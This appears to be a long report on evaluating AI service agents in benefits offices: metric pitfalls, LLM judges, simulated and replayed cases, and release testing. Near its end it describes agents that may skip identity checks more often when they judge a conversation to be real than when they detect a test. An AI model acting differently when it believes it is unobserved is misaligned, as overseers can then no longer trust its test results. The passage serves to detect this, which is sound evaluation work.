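An institution may try to prevent leaks with a filter that blocks any of the agent's messages that seem to contain protected information. Suppose the agent sends 10,000 messages a month, of which 100 contain something the recipient should not have and 4,000 contain personal information the client is owed, such as the income figure behind a decision. A moderate filter stops 90% of the leaks but also blocks 5% of the messages containing information the client is owed. A strict filter stops 98% of the leaks but blocks 15% of those messages.

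| | No filter | Moderate filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks that get through | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Owed messages blocked | 0 | 200 | 600 |

The strict filter stops eight more leaks than the moderate one, but it also blocks 400 more messages that clients should have received. If the office reports only leaks, the strict filter will look best because those omissions aren't counted. It causes 50 omissions for each additional leak it prevents, so it makes sense only if a leak is on average more than 50 times as bad as an omission. That may well be true for the address of someone in hiding, but it probably isn't for most of a benefits file.

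The agent that leaked least in Guo and colleagues' tests still completed 97.1% of its tasks, but this doesn't show that an institution can avoid this trade-off. They designed the tasks so that nobody needed the protected information, and an agent could therefore withhold all of it without completing fewer tasks. In casework, an agent must give one person the same income figure that it must withhold from another. A test of the trade-off would have to include both people's requests and score the agent's responses to them together.

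A filter that looks for patterns, such as card numbers, also works best on the information that agents already protect fairly well. It would miss many preferences and household details, which have no fixed format, and it might block a legitimate notice because it contains an account number. Checking who the recipient is before deciding what the message may contain should do less damage. Blocked messages should go to a caseworker, who can release or correct them so that the client still gets them, though late. Until the client receives a message, the office should count it as missing, even though the trace shows that the agent wrote it.

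## Why the quality of dealing with people is hard to measure

A client can receive every notice she is owed, on time and in plain language, and still be badly served. People use "service quality" for at least four different things:

- whether the office solved the client's problem
- whether the client was satisfied
- whether the agent treated the client fairly and with respect
- what effect the case had on the client's life afterwards

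Suppose a man claims a disability benefit for which he does not qualify. The agent reads all his evidence, correctly refuses the claim, explains the rule, tells him how to appeal and mentions another benefit that he could probably get. He gives the agent one star out of five. The agent treated him well, but he is dissatisfied and still short of money. Whether the conversation helped him depends on whether he claims the other benefit. Another client may give five stars to an agent that cheerfully pays her too much, and find out a year later that she has to repay the excess.

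People's satisfaction with a service varies with the decision they receive. *DWP claimant service and experience survey 2012* (Howat, Norden and Romanou, 2013) reports interviews with 7,022 people who had recently dealt with Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Satisfaction with the service was 86% among people awarded one disability benefit and 91% among those awarded another, compared with 61% among people refused either benefit. The survey doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the refusal itself and how much from worse service.

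Still, 18% of the refused claimants were very satisfied. Of these, 45% said the decision was explained very clearly, compared with 18% of the other refused claimants. They were also more likely to think the decision had taken a reasonable time (76% compared with 39%). A good explanation may therefore soften a refusal. But the very satisfied group was only about 70 people, and satisfied people may answer every question more favourably.

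### Five common measures

Institutions mostly rely on figures that their systems already produce.

| Measure | What it counts | Who is missing | How it can improve while service gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution rate | Contacts recorded as solved | Clients who got a wrong answer and believed it | The agent sounds more certain, so fewer clients question it |
| Containment rate | Contacts that end without a human | Clients who wanted a person but could not reach one | The office hides the option to ask for a human |
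| Repeat contact | Clients who return about the same problem within a set time | Clients who gave up or returned by another route | Coming back becomes harder |
| Handling time | Minutes or messages per contact | Time clients spend waiting and finding documents | The agent stops asking about unusual circumstances |
| Rating | Scores from clients who answer | Everyone who does not answer | Unhappy clients leave before the rating question appears |

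The resolution rate depends heavily on how the software counts customers who stop responding. Intercom, which sells the customer-service agent Fin, counts a resolution if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, or leaves without asking for more help, which it calls an "assumed resolution". Even a customer who appears to confirm may still need help. In the Intercom forum post *Is there a way to make FIN AI to not abruptly close*, aestandante complained that customers who reply "okay thanks" often have more to ask. Intercom's support staff answered that such a reply can count as a confirmed resolution and close the chat.

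If a customer never answers a clarifying question, Fin records the conversation as abandoned rather than resolved. Salesforce counts every interaction that ends without a handover as resolved, and separately records the resolutions that customers confirm. Resolution rates from different vendors may therefore not be comparable.

Suppose the benefits office's agent has 1,000 conversations. In 300 the client says thanks, in 400 the client leaves silently after an answer, in 100 the client drops out before getting an answer, and in 200 the client reaches a human. If the office counts both thanks and silence after an answer as success, the resolution rate is 70%. The office then phones all 700 of those clients and learns that the agent solved the problem for 280 who said thanks and 240 who left silently, so the true rate is 52%. The containment rate is 80%, because it also includes the 100 who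 dropped out. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* criticises containment for this reason, though its publisher charges by resolution and so has an interest in promoting that measure.

Repeat contacts can correct some of these errors, but only if the office can recognise them as repeats. According to a post on Intercom's forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), Intercom deducts a resolution when the customer reopens the same conversation, but not when they email or phone a few days later. An office should therefore link contacts by client, not by conversation. Even then, it may miss poor service. On Alibaba's platform, ratings of the supervised agent's chats fell, but repeat contacts did not clearly change.

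### Who answers the rating question

Suppose the benefits agent closes the cases of 8,500 clients in March, and the office asks all of them whether they were satisfied. In fact 6,800 (80%) are satisfied and 1,700 are not. One in five of the satisfied clients replies (1,360), but only one in twenty of the dissatisfied clients does (85). The office reports that 1,360 of 1,445 clients, or 94%, were satisfied.

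In April the service gets worse, and only 6,000 clients are satisfied (71%). The agent's conversations have also become so long that most unhappy clients leave before the satisfaction question appears. The office receives 1,200 satisfied replies and 50 dissatisfied ones, and reports that satisfaction has risen to 96%.

The confidence interval for March, 94% plus or minus about one percentage point, is valid only if the clients who answered were a random sample. If they weren't, the true figure could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the 7,055 clients who didn't answer were satisfied, to 99%, if all of them were. The replies can also understate satisfaction, when angry clients are the most eager to answer.

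The office could phone a random 200 of the clients who did not reply. If it reached all of them and 154 were satisfied (77%), its estimate for March would be

(1,360 + 0.77 × 7,055) / 8,500,

or about 80%, which is correct. In practice some of the 200 will not pick up, so some uncertainty will remain, but much less than before.

Carefully sampled surveys can also leave out important groups. The DWP's *Customer Experience Survey* for 2024 to 2025 covers only people who had recently been in contact, so it leaves out anyone who had given up trying. For new claims for a children's disability benefit, the DWP sampled only customers whose claims had started, which would exclude families whose claims it refused. Refused claimants were much less satisfied in 2012, so leaving them out probably makes the results look better.

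### Lipsky on frontline work

These problems are older than AI. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that the performance of teachers, police officers, social workers and other frontline public employees is extremely difficult to measure.

The goals of such work are vague or conflict with each other. A fall in the number of people on welfare is an improvement only if the aim is to have fewer recipients, the economy has not changed, and the office has not discouraged people from applying. Usually, no one knows what would have happened to the clients without the service. A training scheme that finds work for 40% of its participants may be excellent if they were hard to employ, but poor if most would have found work anyway.

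Frontline workers also use discretion, often where no supervisor can see them. Their clients cannot easily correct them, because a poor person who needs welfare has nowhere else to go, and the agency loses little by treating that person badly. Clients rarely know how the agency treats others, so they may accept poor service as normal. Lipsky adds that clients often act humbly to avoid offending the worker. If so, a good rating from someone who depends on the agency may partly reflect caution.

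Agencies still need figures, so they count what is easy to count, and workers adjust to the count. Lipsky collected several examples:

- When an employment agency began to evaluate its work by placement rates, the sociologist Peter Blau found, counsellors turned to the clients who were easiest to place.
- Police officers met their monthly quota of traffic tickets in a single day.
- Police reduced serious crime on paper by recording burglaries as larcenies.
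- Housing inspectors visited more premises by spending less time at each and lowering their standards.

Some US food-assistance agencies even falsified the quality reviews that measured their own errors.

Much of this applies to an AI agent. A benefits office's goals are no clearer when software does the work, and its clients still have nowhere else to go, unlike a bank's customers, who can usually move their accounts. The missing comparison is also still a problem, but an office can reduce it by randomly assigning some clients to the agent and others to caseworkers, then comparing the two groups' incomes, debts and appeals six months later. This would estimate the average effect of using the agent, though not its effect on any one client.

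Agents can be supervised more closely than human caseworkers because a reviewer can read the trace of every conversation. An agent also has no colleagues who protect it from scrutiny. But clients may be worse off because they have less power over an agent. Lipsky observed that clients have some power over a busy worker because they can take up her time. An agent's time costs almost nothing, so a client who keeps objecting puts little pressure on the office.

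According to the Russell Sage Foundation's page on *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky shows in the book's thirtieth anniversary edition that such agencies can be, and regularly are, brought into line with public purposes.

### Rewarding only what can be measured

In Lipsky's examples, people change their behaviour to suit a measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out mathematically when an employer should expect this. In one of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a remodelling contractor finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail.

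Let *t*ₘ be the attention he gives to the measured task and *t*ᵤ the attention he gives to the unmeasured one. His cost depends only on the total, *t*ₘ + *t*ᵤ. His pay is α*x* + β, where *x* is his measured performance, α is the reward per unit of *x*, and β is a fixed sum. If *t*ᵤ is zero, the job is worthless to the owner, however punctual the work is.

If α is positive, an hour spent on finishing early earns the contractor money and an hour spent on courtesy does not, though both take the same effort. He spends no time on courtesy, so the job is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't mind working up to a point, so he still does some work if α is zero. He also doesn't care how he divides his time, so he follows the owner's wishes. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if he is indifferent to risk.

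The result is less extreme if the two tasks compete only partly. Let ρ be the attention that the unmeasured task loses for each extra unit the worker gives to the measured one. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, the best reward is

α = *B*ₘ − ρ × *B*ᵤ,

where *B*ₘ and *B*ᵤ are the values to the employer of a little more attention to each task. If these values are 10 and 8 and ρ is 0.5, the reward should be 6, not 10. If *B*ᵤ is 20, it should be zero. When the tasks help each other, ρ is negative and the reward should be higher than 10. For example, a caseworker who learns a client's circumstances properly may both decide faster and explain the decision better.

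The premise about effort does not apply directly to an AI agent. A language model receives no wage and needs almost no extra computation to write a considerate sentence, so working quickly need not make it less courteous. A limit on messages or computing time would bring the trade-off back, since an agent that must close a case within six messages may have to choose between asking a question and explaining a rule.

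Selection can have the same effect as a reward. Suppose the benefits office tries 20 versions of its agent's instructions and keeps the one with the highest containment rate. That may be the version that best discourages clients from asking for a human, even if neither its writers nor the model intended this. Rewards also still influence the people around the agent, such as managers with targets and vendors who charge per resolution. A vendor that wants its contract renewed also has some reason to care about quality, but only the quality the buyer can see.

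Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest separating jobs, so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. An office could leave address changes to the agent and give caseworkers the conversations about decisions that cost someone money.

### Can an LLM judge recognise empathy?

If existing figures don't capture how an agent treats people, an office could have an LLM judge read every conversation. *Helping Customers in Distress*, a 2026 study by researchers at the bank NatWest, tested this on an agent that questions customers about fraud, scams and disputed payments and routes them to the right team. Experts at the bank held conversations with the agent and rated them yes or no on ten criteria. GPT-4.1 then rated conversations on the same criteria.

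The model and the experts agreed in 76% to 92% of ratings on objective criteria, such as compliance and factual accuracy (the paper's results section gives the lower figure as 79%). They agreed in only about 60% of ratings on empathy and customer frustration, which may be no better than chance. If both had independently answered "yes" three-quarters of the time, they would have agreed on 62.5% of conversations. The paper reports neither kappa nor how often the experts agreed with one another, so the low agreement may be due to the model, the experts or the question.

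The test conditions also limit how far the result applies to people in real distress. The main trials used about 3,000 synthetic cases, in which language models imitated customers from old telephone transcripts. The experts played customers. Someone who has just lost her savings might react differently to the same words.

Other studies found much better agreement on empathy. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers, language models and three experts use 21 questions from four sets of criteria to rate 200 conversations in which one person supported another. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes near misses less than large disagreements. The median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

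Both figures varied widely with the question. Experts agreed fairly well on whether the supporter had encouraged the other person to say more (0.69) or given practical advice (0.77), but less on whether the supporter had shown understanding (0.43). The model tended to do badly on the questions the experts disagreed about. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) used six of the same questions with another model, gpt-oss-120b, and got a mean kappa of 0.58, but only 0.35 on whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions.

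An office will therefore get more reliable results if it asks about behaviour that a reader can point to in the text. "Did the agent acknowledge that the client had lost her job?" is a better question than "Was the agent empathetic?"

A judge may also be better at comparing agents than at finding individual bad conversations. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between human and LLM ratings of 300 samples of model behaviour ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the ratings for each model improved agreement substantially, because random differences partly cancelled out. Averaging would not remove a bias that the judge applies to every agent.

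Clients' own ratings are no substitute for this kind of review. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied about 9,000 replies that GPT-5.6 generated to Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. The model agreed with the writer's view of who was to blame more often when told to act as a friend, and less often when told to act as a therapist. Lay raters found the two styles about equally helpful, and noticed only 60% of the cases of agreement that both clinically trained raters had identified. Two LLM judges agreed substantially with the trained raters.

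The lay raters were reading other people's conversations, so the writers might have judged differently. But the same problem could easily arise in casework. An agent that tells a claimant who has been refused "you're right, this is unfair" may get a good rating while encouraging a hopeless appeal. Experts and judges can recognise respectful behaviour in a transcript, but they can't tell whether the client felt respected.

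### Differences that averages hide

Suppose 9,000 of the benefits office's clients are comfortable online and 1,000 are not. A new version of the agent raises the share who get the right help from 90% to 93% in the larger group, but lowers it from 70% to 55% in the smaller one. The overall share rises from 88% to about 89%, so the office reports an improvement.

Average satisfaction can hide wide differences between benefits. The DWP's *Customer Experience Survey* for 2021 to 2022 found that 77% of new customers were satisfied with the time it took to decide their claims. The figure was 96% for Attendance Allowance, which is for older people who need care, but only 59% for the disability benefit PIP. DWP Digital's *Measuring satisfaction with DWP's services* (2015) called satisfaction a blunt measure, even though 82% of customers were satisfied that year, and argued that an organisation learns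 more about how to improve from customers who are not satisfied.

Even among people on the same benefit, those with a limiting disability were more likely to be dissatisfied. In the 2012 survey, 26% of people on the sickness benefit ESA who had a limiting disability were dissatisfied, compared with 19% of those without one. On Disability Living Allowance the figures were 20% and 11%, but Howat and colleagues point out that most of those without a limiting disability had contacted the DWP on someone else's behalf, so that gap may partly reflect the difference between claiming for oneself and helping someone else to claim.

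People who have trouble using a channel may be missing from the data collected through it. The 2012 survey was by telephone, and only 20 of the 116 people who asked for a written questionnaire instead returned a valid one. The survey also included too few people whose first language was not English to analyse them separately. NatWest's agent blocks messages in other languages, and the researchers counted this as a success of its safety filters. A customer who can describe a fraud only in Polish would therefore not count towards the agent's error rate, even if the bank served him badly.

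Increasing the overall sample is an inefficient way to find such differences. If the benefits office draws 400 clients at random, only about 40 will come from the smaller group, and a result of 55% for that group will have a confidence interval of about 40% to 70%. If it draws 200 from each group instead, the interval narrows to about 48% to 62%. It must then weight the groups nine to one when it calculates the overall figure.

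An office can test for unequal treatment more directly by giving the agent pairs of simulated cases with identical facts, one written in fluent English and the other in beginner's English. It can then compare the decisions, how much proof the agent asks for, and how often each kind of client reaches a human.

### Using several measures together

A manager could reasonably reply that although every measure has faults, several are still better than none. If the containment rate rises while more clients phone about the same problem, the agent is probably turning people away. If ratings fall but outcome accuracy and the quality of explanations hold steady, the office may have refused more claims that month. Looking at ratings separately for granted and refused claims would help show whether that was the cause.

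Checking measures against each other works when they miss different problems. The five common measures all miss clients who give up. Suppose the office makes the option to ask for a human harder to find, and 300 more clients a month give up after an unhelpful answer. The software counts their cases as resolved and contained. These clients don't come back, their conversations are short, and they leave before the rating question. All five measures stay the same or improve, so their agreement seems to confirm that the service has not got worse.

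Combining the measures into one score would not help, and setting a target for that score would give staff and vendors a reason to improve whichever part is easiest to change. It is safer to set no targets for some measures and to look directly for the people missing from the data. Each month, the office could phone a random sample of clients who stopped halfway, ask what they had wanted, and check whether they ever got it.

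## Testing an agent before and during its release

Phoning clients who gave up halfway reveals harm only after the agent has caused it. An office can find many errors earlier with five test designs, ranging from a fixed script to a live trial. The more realistic designs cost more, and the most realistic put real clients at risk, so an office would normally use them in this order.

| Design | What the office compares | Source of the reference decision | Errors it misses |
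|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted test | The agent's response to fixed messages with the expected response | The script's author | Those in situations the author did not think of |
| Simulated clients | The records and trace of a whole conversation with the required ones | The task's author, often with an LLM judge | Those that only real clients provoke |
| Replay of past cases | The agent's decision on a closed case with the earlier decision | The original caseworker, or experts who rework the case | Those the agent shares with caseworkers, and those after it asks a new question |
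| Silent running | The agent's proposal with a caseworker's decision on the same live case | The caseworker, or experts who decide separately | Those that depend on how clients react to the agent |
| Staged or randomised release | Clients served by the agent with clients served by caseworkers | Reviewers who sample both groups | Very rare ones, and those that take years to appear |

In a scripted test, the office writes all the client's messages in advance. For example, it could upload payslips showing £1,200 every four weeks and check that the agent enters £1,300 a month. Such tests are cheap and suit single decisions, but they work badly for conversations because the script sends its next message regardless of what the agent has just asked.

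### How far simulated clients resemble real ones

In benchmarks such as *τ-bench* and *CXBench*, a language model plays the client and answers the agent's questions. The score therefore depends on that model as well as on the agent. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64% to 80% across seven simulators.

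They also checked whether the simulated customers followed their own instructions. In 24.4% of the agent's successes, the customer had broken at least one. The most common breach was giving information before the agent asked for it. For example, one telecoms customer opened with his name and phone number. These breaches hardly changed the success rate, but in successful runs the agent made about one fewer tool call. Finding out the facts is much of the job in casework, and an office that scores only outcomes would not notice that the client had done part of it for the agent.

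A simulator that follows its instructions may still behave unlike a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customers in 165 tasks from *τ-bench*. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often as people. People also gave fewer details at once and complained more sharply.

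Telling a simulator to act more like real people can make it less realistic overall. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to act more like the people in their study, some of its habits moved closer to those of the participants, but its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

The participants often disagreed with the benchmark's automatic score. They considered 70.6% of the failures it recorded to be successes, and 33% of the successes to be failures or only partial successes. These disagreements don't show whether the participants or the score was right, since a customer may be happy with an agent that broke a policy.

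Simulators also hide differences between groups of people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks with participants in four countries. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the AAVE group at that age had only 22 people.

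An office can't correct for the simulator by subtracting a fixed number of points. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks it had solved in three of five runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time. Chance may explain part of the first difference, because a task that fails five times will often go better on a new attempt, but it is a less likely explanation for the second. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of the same tasks with people.

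### A test built from real workflows

A test can use simulated clients but take its tasks from real work. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this at the business-phone company Dialpad in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*. They used a language model to extract the steps that human agents had taken in about 350,000 customer conversations. They grouped and filtered these into 80 written procedures, then used the procedures to build 500 scenarios. Software imitated the company's tools, and a language model played the customers.

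Each of 17 models attempted every scenario. A program checked that the agent had called the required tools, had recovered from any call to an unavailable tool, and had brought the conversation to an end. Five LLM judges then graded each conversation separately. To pass, the agent had to reach a suitable ending, follow the procedure and the safety rules closely, and claim no action that it had not taken. It also had to pass the program's check. Five of the models show the range:

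| Model | Passed by the program | Average across judges | Lowest and highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.6% | 45.0% | 33.8% to 58.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4% | 35.9% | 25.0% to 50.6% |
| GPT-5 | 78.0% | 25.0% | 13.0% to 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8% | 21.6% | 14.6% to 31.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 86.8% | 10.8% | 6.6% to 17.0% |

An office that relied on the program would prefer Ministral-8B to Qwen3.5-9B, but all five judges ranked Qwen3.5-9B higher. All five also put GPT-5.4 first. The judges' ranking is therefore better supported than their pass rates, which vary a great deal. Agreement between pairs of judges averaged a kappa of 0.52. Without a human reference, nobody knows which judge was most accurate.

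The 45% is also a poor guide to what the best agents can do. The researchers minimized the models' reasoning where they could, which probably lowered the scores. They also used only scenarios that GPT-5.5 had completed successfully, which probably raised the scores by removing harder cases. GPT-5.5 served as a judge and was not among the models tested.

### Replaying past cases

In a replay test, the office gives the agent the documents and messages from a closed case and compares its decision with the original one. The cases are real, so they include blurred payslips and contradictory addresses that a task author might not invent. The office has to restore the records as they were before the original decision, because a later note such as "payment reduced after review" would give away the answer.

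Replay stops working once the agent asks a question that the caseworker didn't ask. For example, the caseworker may have asked a client whether she had changed employer, while the agent asks whether her payslip covers four weeks or a month. The file contains no answer to the agent's question. If the test continues with the recorded reply, the client appears to ignore the question. If a language model makes up an answer, the test becomes a simulation. If the office drops such cases, it loses the ones in which the agent differs most from caseworkers. If the agent had a 10% chance of departing from the record in this way at each turn, only about 48% of seven-turn conversations would remain comparable to the end, and they would tend to be the simpler ones.

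An office can avoid the problem by replaying a case only up to a chosen point and scoring the agent's next step. This works for decisions such as which document to request or whether to escalate, but it can't show whether the agent would later have recovered from asking a bad question. Replaying whole cases works best when all the evidence was in the file before work began.

The earlier decision is also an imperfect standard for judging the agent. The caseworker may have made a mistake, applied a rule that has since changed, or relied on a phone call that nobody recorded. If caseworkers are wrong in 6% of cases and the agent is wrong in a different 4%, the two will disagree in 10% of cases, and the agent will appear to make errors in all of them, while an agent that made exactly the same mistakes as the caseworkers would appear to make none.

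If experts rework only the cases where the agent and the caseworker disagreed, they avoid counting the caseworker's errors against the agent, but they miss the errors that both made. The experts should therefore also rework a random sample of the cases where the two agreed, without knowing either decision.

Replay can still help identify what to fix. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, replayed past conversations with a customer-service agent to learn whether its failures came from searching for the right help article, ranking the candidates or choosing among them. They improved the ranking and then tested it on 200 sessions they had kept sealed. The right article ranked first 79.2% of the time, up from 69.4%, but session accuracy rose only from 86.5% to 88.5%. A large improvement in one component may therefore improve the final result only slightly.

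### Running silently beside caseworkers

In silent running, the agent receives current cases and proposes decisions that have no effect. A caseworker decides each case without seeing the proposal, so she can't defer to it, and the office then compares the two decisions. Silent running avoids several faults of replay, since the rules, forms and clients are current and the file can't contain the later outcome. It also exposes practical problems, such as a payroll system that is slow on Mondays.

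But the client is still answering the caseworker, so the agent can't follow up on its own questions. The office also doesn't learn whether clients would have trusted the agent, misunderstood it or left. And the office can't let the agent change records, so errors in that step stay hidden.

### Staged and randomised release

In a staged release, an office gives the agent a small share of live cases and increases that share if the results are good. In a randomised release, the office randomly assigns each client to the agent or a caseworker. An office can do both, for example by assigning a random 5% of suitable cases to the agent in the first month and 20% in the second.

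Randomisation matters because offices usually start the agent on easy cases. If the agent gets 97% of simple address changes right and caseworkers get 94% of everything else right, comparing those rates doesn't show which is better. If an office assigns cases at random, the two groups of cases differ only by chance, apart from who handled them. Reviewers can then rework a sample from each group without knowing who handled each case.

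After their agent launched, Wu and colleagues used the same criteria to review two equal-sized production samples, one from the agent and one from the older system. The agent was right in 89.52% of sessions and the older system in 79.00%. These results come from real customers, but the gap measures the agent's effect only if the two systems served similar customers.

Even a randomised release can miss effects that reach both groups. If the agent shortens the queue, clients who see a caseworker also get faster service, and the comparison will understate the benefit. Caseworkers left with only difficult cases may become exhausted, and the comparison may also miss that harm. Randomising whole offices captures more of these effects, but a precise result requires many offices.

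### What teams do in practice

Many teams appear to rely more on human judgement than on formal test sets. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of respondents with deployed or pilot agents said they used human checks to evaluate them, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose more than one method.

These percentages come from only 31 answers. The researchers recruited people who build agents through a summit and an online course at Berkeley, an industry meetup and social networks. They received 306 valid responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use, and every question was optional. For a random sample of 31, the 95% confidence interval for the 74% would run from about 59% to 90%. This sample was not random, so the survey can't show how common human checks are among agents in general.

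Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, starting with their own contacts at large technology companies. Fifteen had no set of test cases with expected answers and relied on live comparisons between versions, user feedback and monitoring. In the survey, only 39% had compared their agent with existing software or human work. One reason is that the alternative can be hard to isolate. For instance, one team's personnel agent had replaced a mixture of people and older software.

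### The trial behind the 40 percent

Nava's chatbot for benefits caseworkers is a rare case in which researchers made a comparison with people. The 40 percent improvement reported in the press comes from an experiment described in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 multiple-choice questions each about SNAP. The 31 who worked without suggestions got 49% right on average, and the 94 who saw a suggestion beside each question got 70%. The gain was 21 percentage points, or just over 40 percent in relative terms.

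ExecutiveBiz credited the gain to Nava's chatbot, but the caseworkers in the study saw right and wrong suggestions that the researchers had prepared in advance. The share of right suggestions varied from 53% to 100%, and more than half of the caseworkers who received suggestions saw sets that were at least 96% right. Nava's own chatbot got 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions right, and 76% on a subset rewritten as open questions. The result most relevant to the chatbot is probably the 24-point gain among the 17 caseworkers whose suggestions were 80% to 93% right.

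The design made it possible to measure how wrong suggestions affect caseworkers' accuracy. The table shows the share of correct answers on the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion.

| Suggestion | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 54% | 22% |
| Right | 85% | 79% | 68% |
| Wrong | 30% | 22% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer alone, though only four of the 35 questions were easy. Even when 96% to 100% of the suggestions were right, caseworkers got only 76% of answers right. Their opinion of the suggestions' accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with the actual accuracy. Testing the chatbot alone would therefore have poorly predicted how well caseworkers would do with it.

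The 49% also does not measure how often these caseworkers are wrong at work. The questions covered topics where benefit offices often make errors, the caseworkers help people apply but do not decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. A fair human baseline has to let people use their normal manuals and tools.

A live pilot showed whether caseworkers would use the chatbot, which the experiment could not. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, covers 14 weeks with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending 14 prompts each on average, and use declined over time. Nava PBC, the company that runs Nava Labs, says that some caseworkers forgot about it, thought they already knew the answer, or feared that its rules were out of date. Chen and colleagues say the evidence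 that it made the work less burdensome is inconclusive. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's summary of the same evaluation, nevertheless presents a reduction in learning costs as a finding.

### A release test for the benefits office

The benefits office can combine these designs. It would start with three sets of cases:

| Set | Cases | Runs of each | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reports from the past year | 400 | 1 | Comparison with caseworkers |
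| Groups at risk of worse service | 4 groups of 100 | 1 | A separate error rate for each group |
| Dangerous situations | 300 | 8 | Search for missed escalations |

The office should deliberately include cases in which someone is in danger, because a random sample could miss them. If 20 of its 10,000 monthly cases are of this kind, a random sample of 400 has a 45% chance of containing none. The office should collect such cases from past files and ask frontline staff to write more. The cases should cover many different situations, since testing the agent on 300 rewordings of ten situations would show little about how it handles an eleventh.

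Repeated runs help to find occasional failures. If the agent misses a particular danger in 5% of attempts, one run has a 5% chance of revealing it and eight runs have a 34% chance. When a tester finds no failures in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because

(1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ ≈ 0.05.

If the agent misses none of 300 test cases, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1%. At 240 dangerous cases a year, it could still miss two or three people, so the office should keep another safeguard, such as a separate program that scans messages for signs of danger.

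**Comparison with caseworkers.** Caseworkers should decide the same 400 randomly selected reports with their usual tools, and an expert panel should set the reference decisions without knowing who decided what. When the agent escalates a case, the office should score the final decision after the handover. Otherwise the agent could improve its score by passing on every difficult case.

Suppose the agent gets 16 cases wrong and the caseworkers get 24 wrong, including eight that both get wrong. Let *b* be the number that only the caseworkers get wrong (16) and *c* the number that only the agent gets wrong (8). The caseworkers' error rate is higher by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, or two percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is

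√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*,

or 1.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 points in the caseworkers' favour to 4.4 points in the agent's. The office has not shown that the agent is better. But if it decided beforehand to accept an agent no more than one point worse than its caseworkers, this agent passes. With different files for the agent and the caseworkers, the interval would be about a quarter wider.

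These files contain no live conversation, so the office should also have people play the clients in perhaps 60 of the cases, once with the agent and once with a caseworker. The role-players should include older people and people who write little English.

The office should write down the number of cases and the pass marks before testing starts. If an unsafe agent has a 10% chance of passing by luck and the office tests five equally unsafe versions on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is 41%. After a failed test, the office should therefore correct the agent, test it on cases its developers have not seen, and report how many versions it has tested.

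After a month of silent running, the office could give the agent a small random share of live cases. Reviewers would check each of the first 500 cases it closes before that case's payment changes. The office would halt the release at the 30th wrong payment or the first missed danger. An agent with a 4% error rate has about a 2% chance of reaching 30 errors in 500 cases, while one with an 8% error rate has about a 96% chance. Staff can check the total every day without raising the risk of a false alarm, because the total can only go up. Halting whenever the error rate looks high would instead cause many more false alarms in the first few weeks.

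### Why a passed test does not settle later performance

A test result applies to the version, rules and clients in the test. If the supplier replaces the model, the tests need to be repeated, and a new law may change the right answer. People also adapt. Caseworkers may check less carefully after a month without visible errors, and a fraudster who finds a wording that gets past the identity check will use it again.

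The agent may also follow the rules more strictly in a test than it would with a real client, because language models can sometimes detect that a conversation is artificial. Simulated clients provide many clues, such as constant politeness and complete answers.

Suppose the agent skips the identity check in 2% of conversations it treats as real and 0.1% of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 90% of the simulated conversations as tests, the measured rate will be about 0.3%. Running more of the same conversations will narrow the confidence interval around 0.3% but won't move the estimate closer to 2%.

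The office can look for this by comparing the same measure in simulated tests and in live work. A large gap is a warning, though real cases may just be harder. A more direct check is to take real conversations, replace the personal details, and run the agent on two versions of each, up to the same decision. One version contains obvious signs of a test, such as a client called "Test User 7", and the other looks as natural as possible. If the agent follows the rules more often when the signs are present, its test scores are probably too high. If the two versions give the same result, the agent may be ignoring the signs, or it may have recognised both as tests.

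## Reviewing a sample of closed cases

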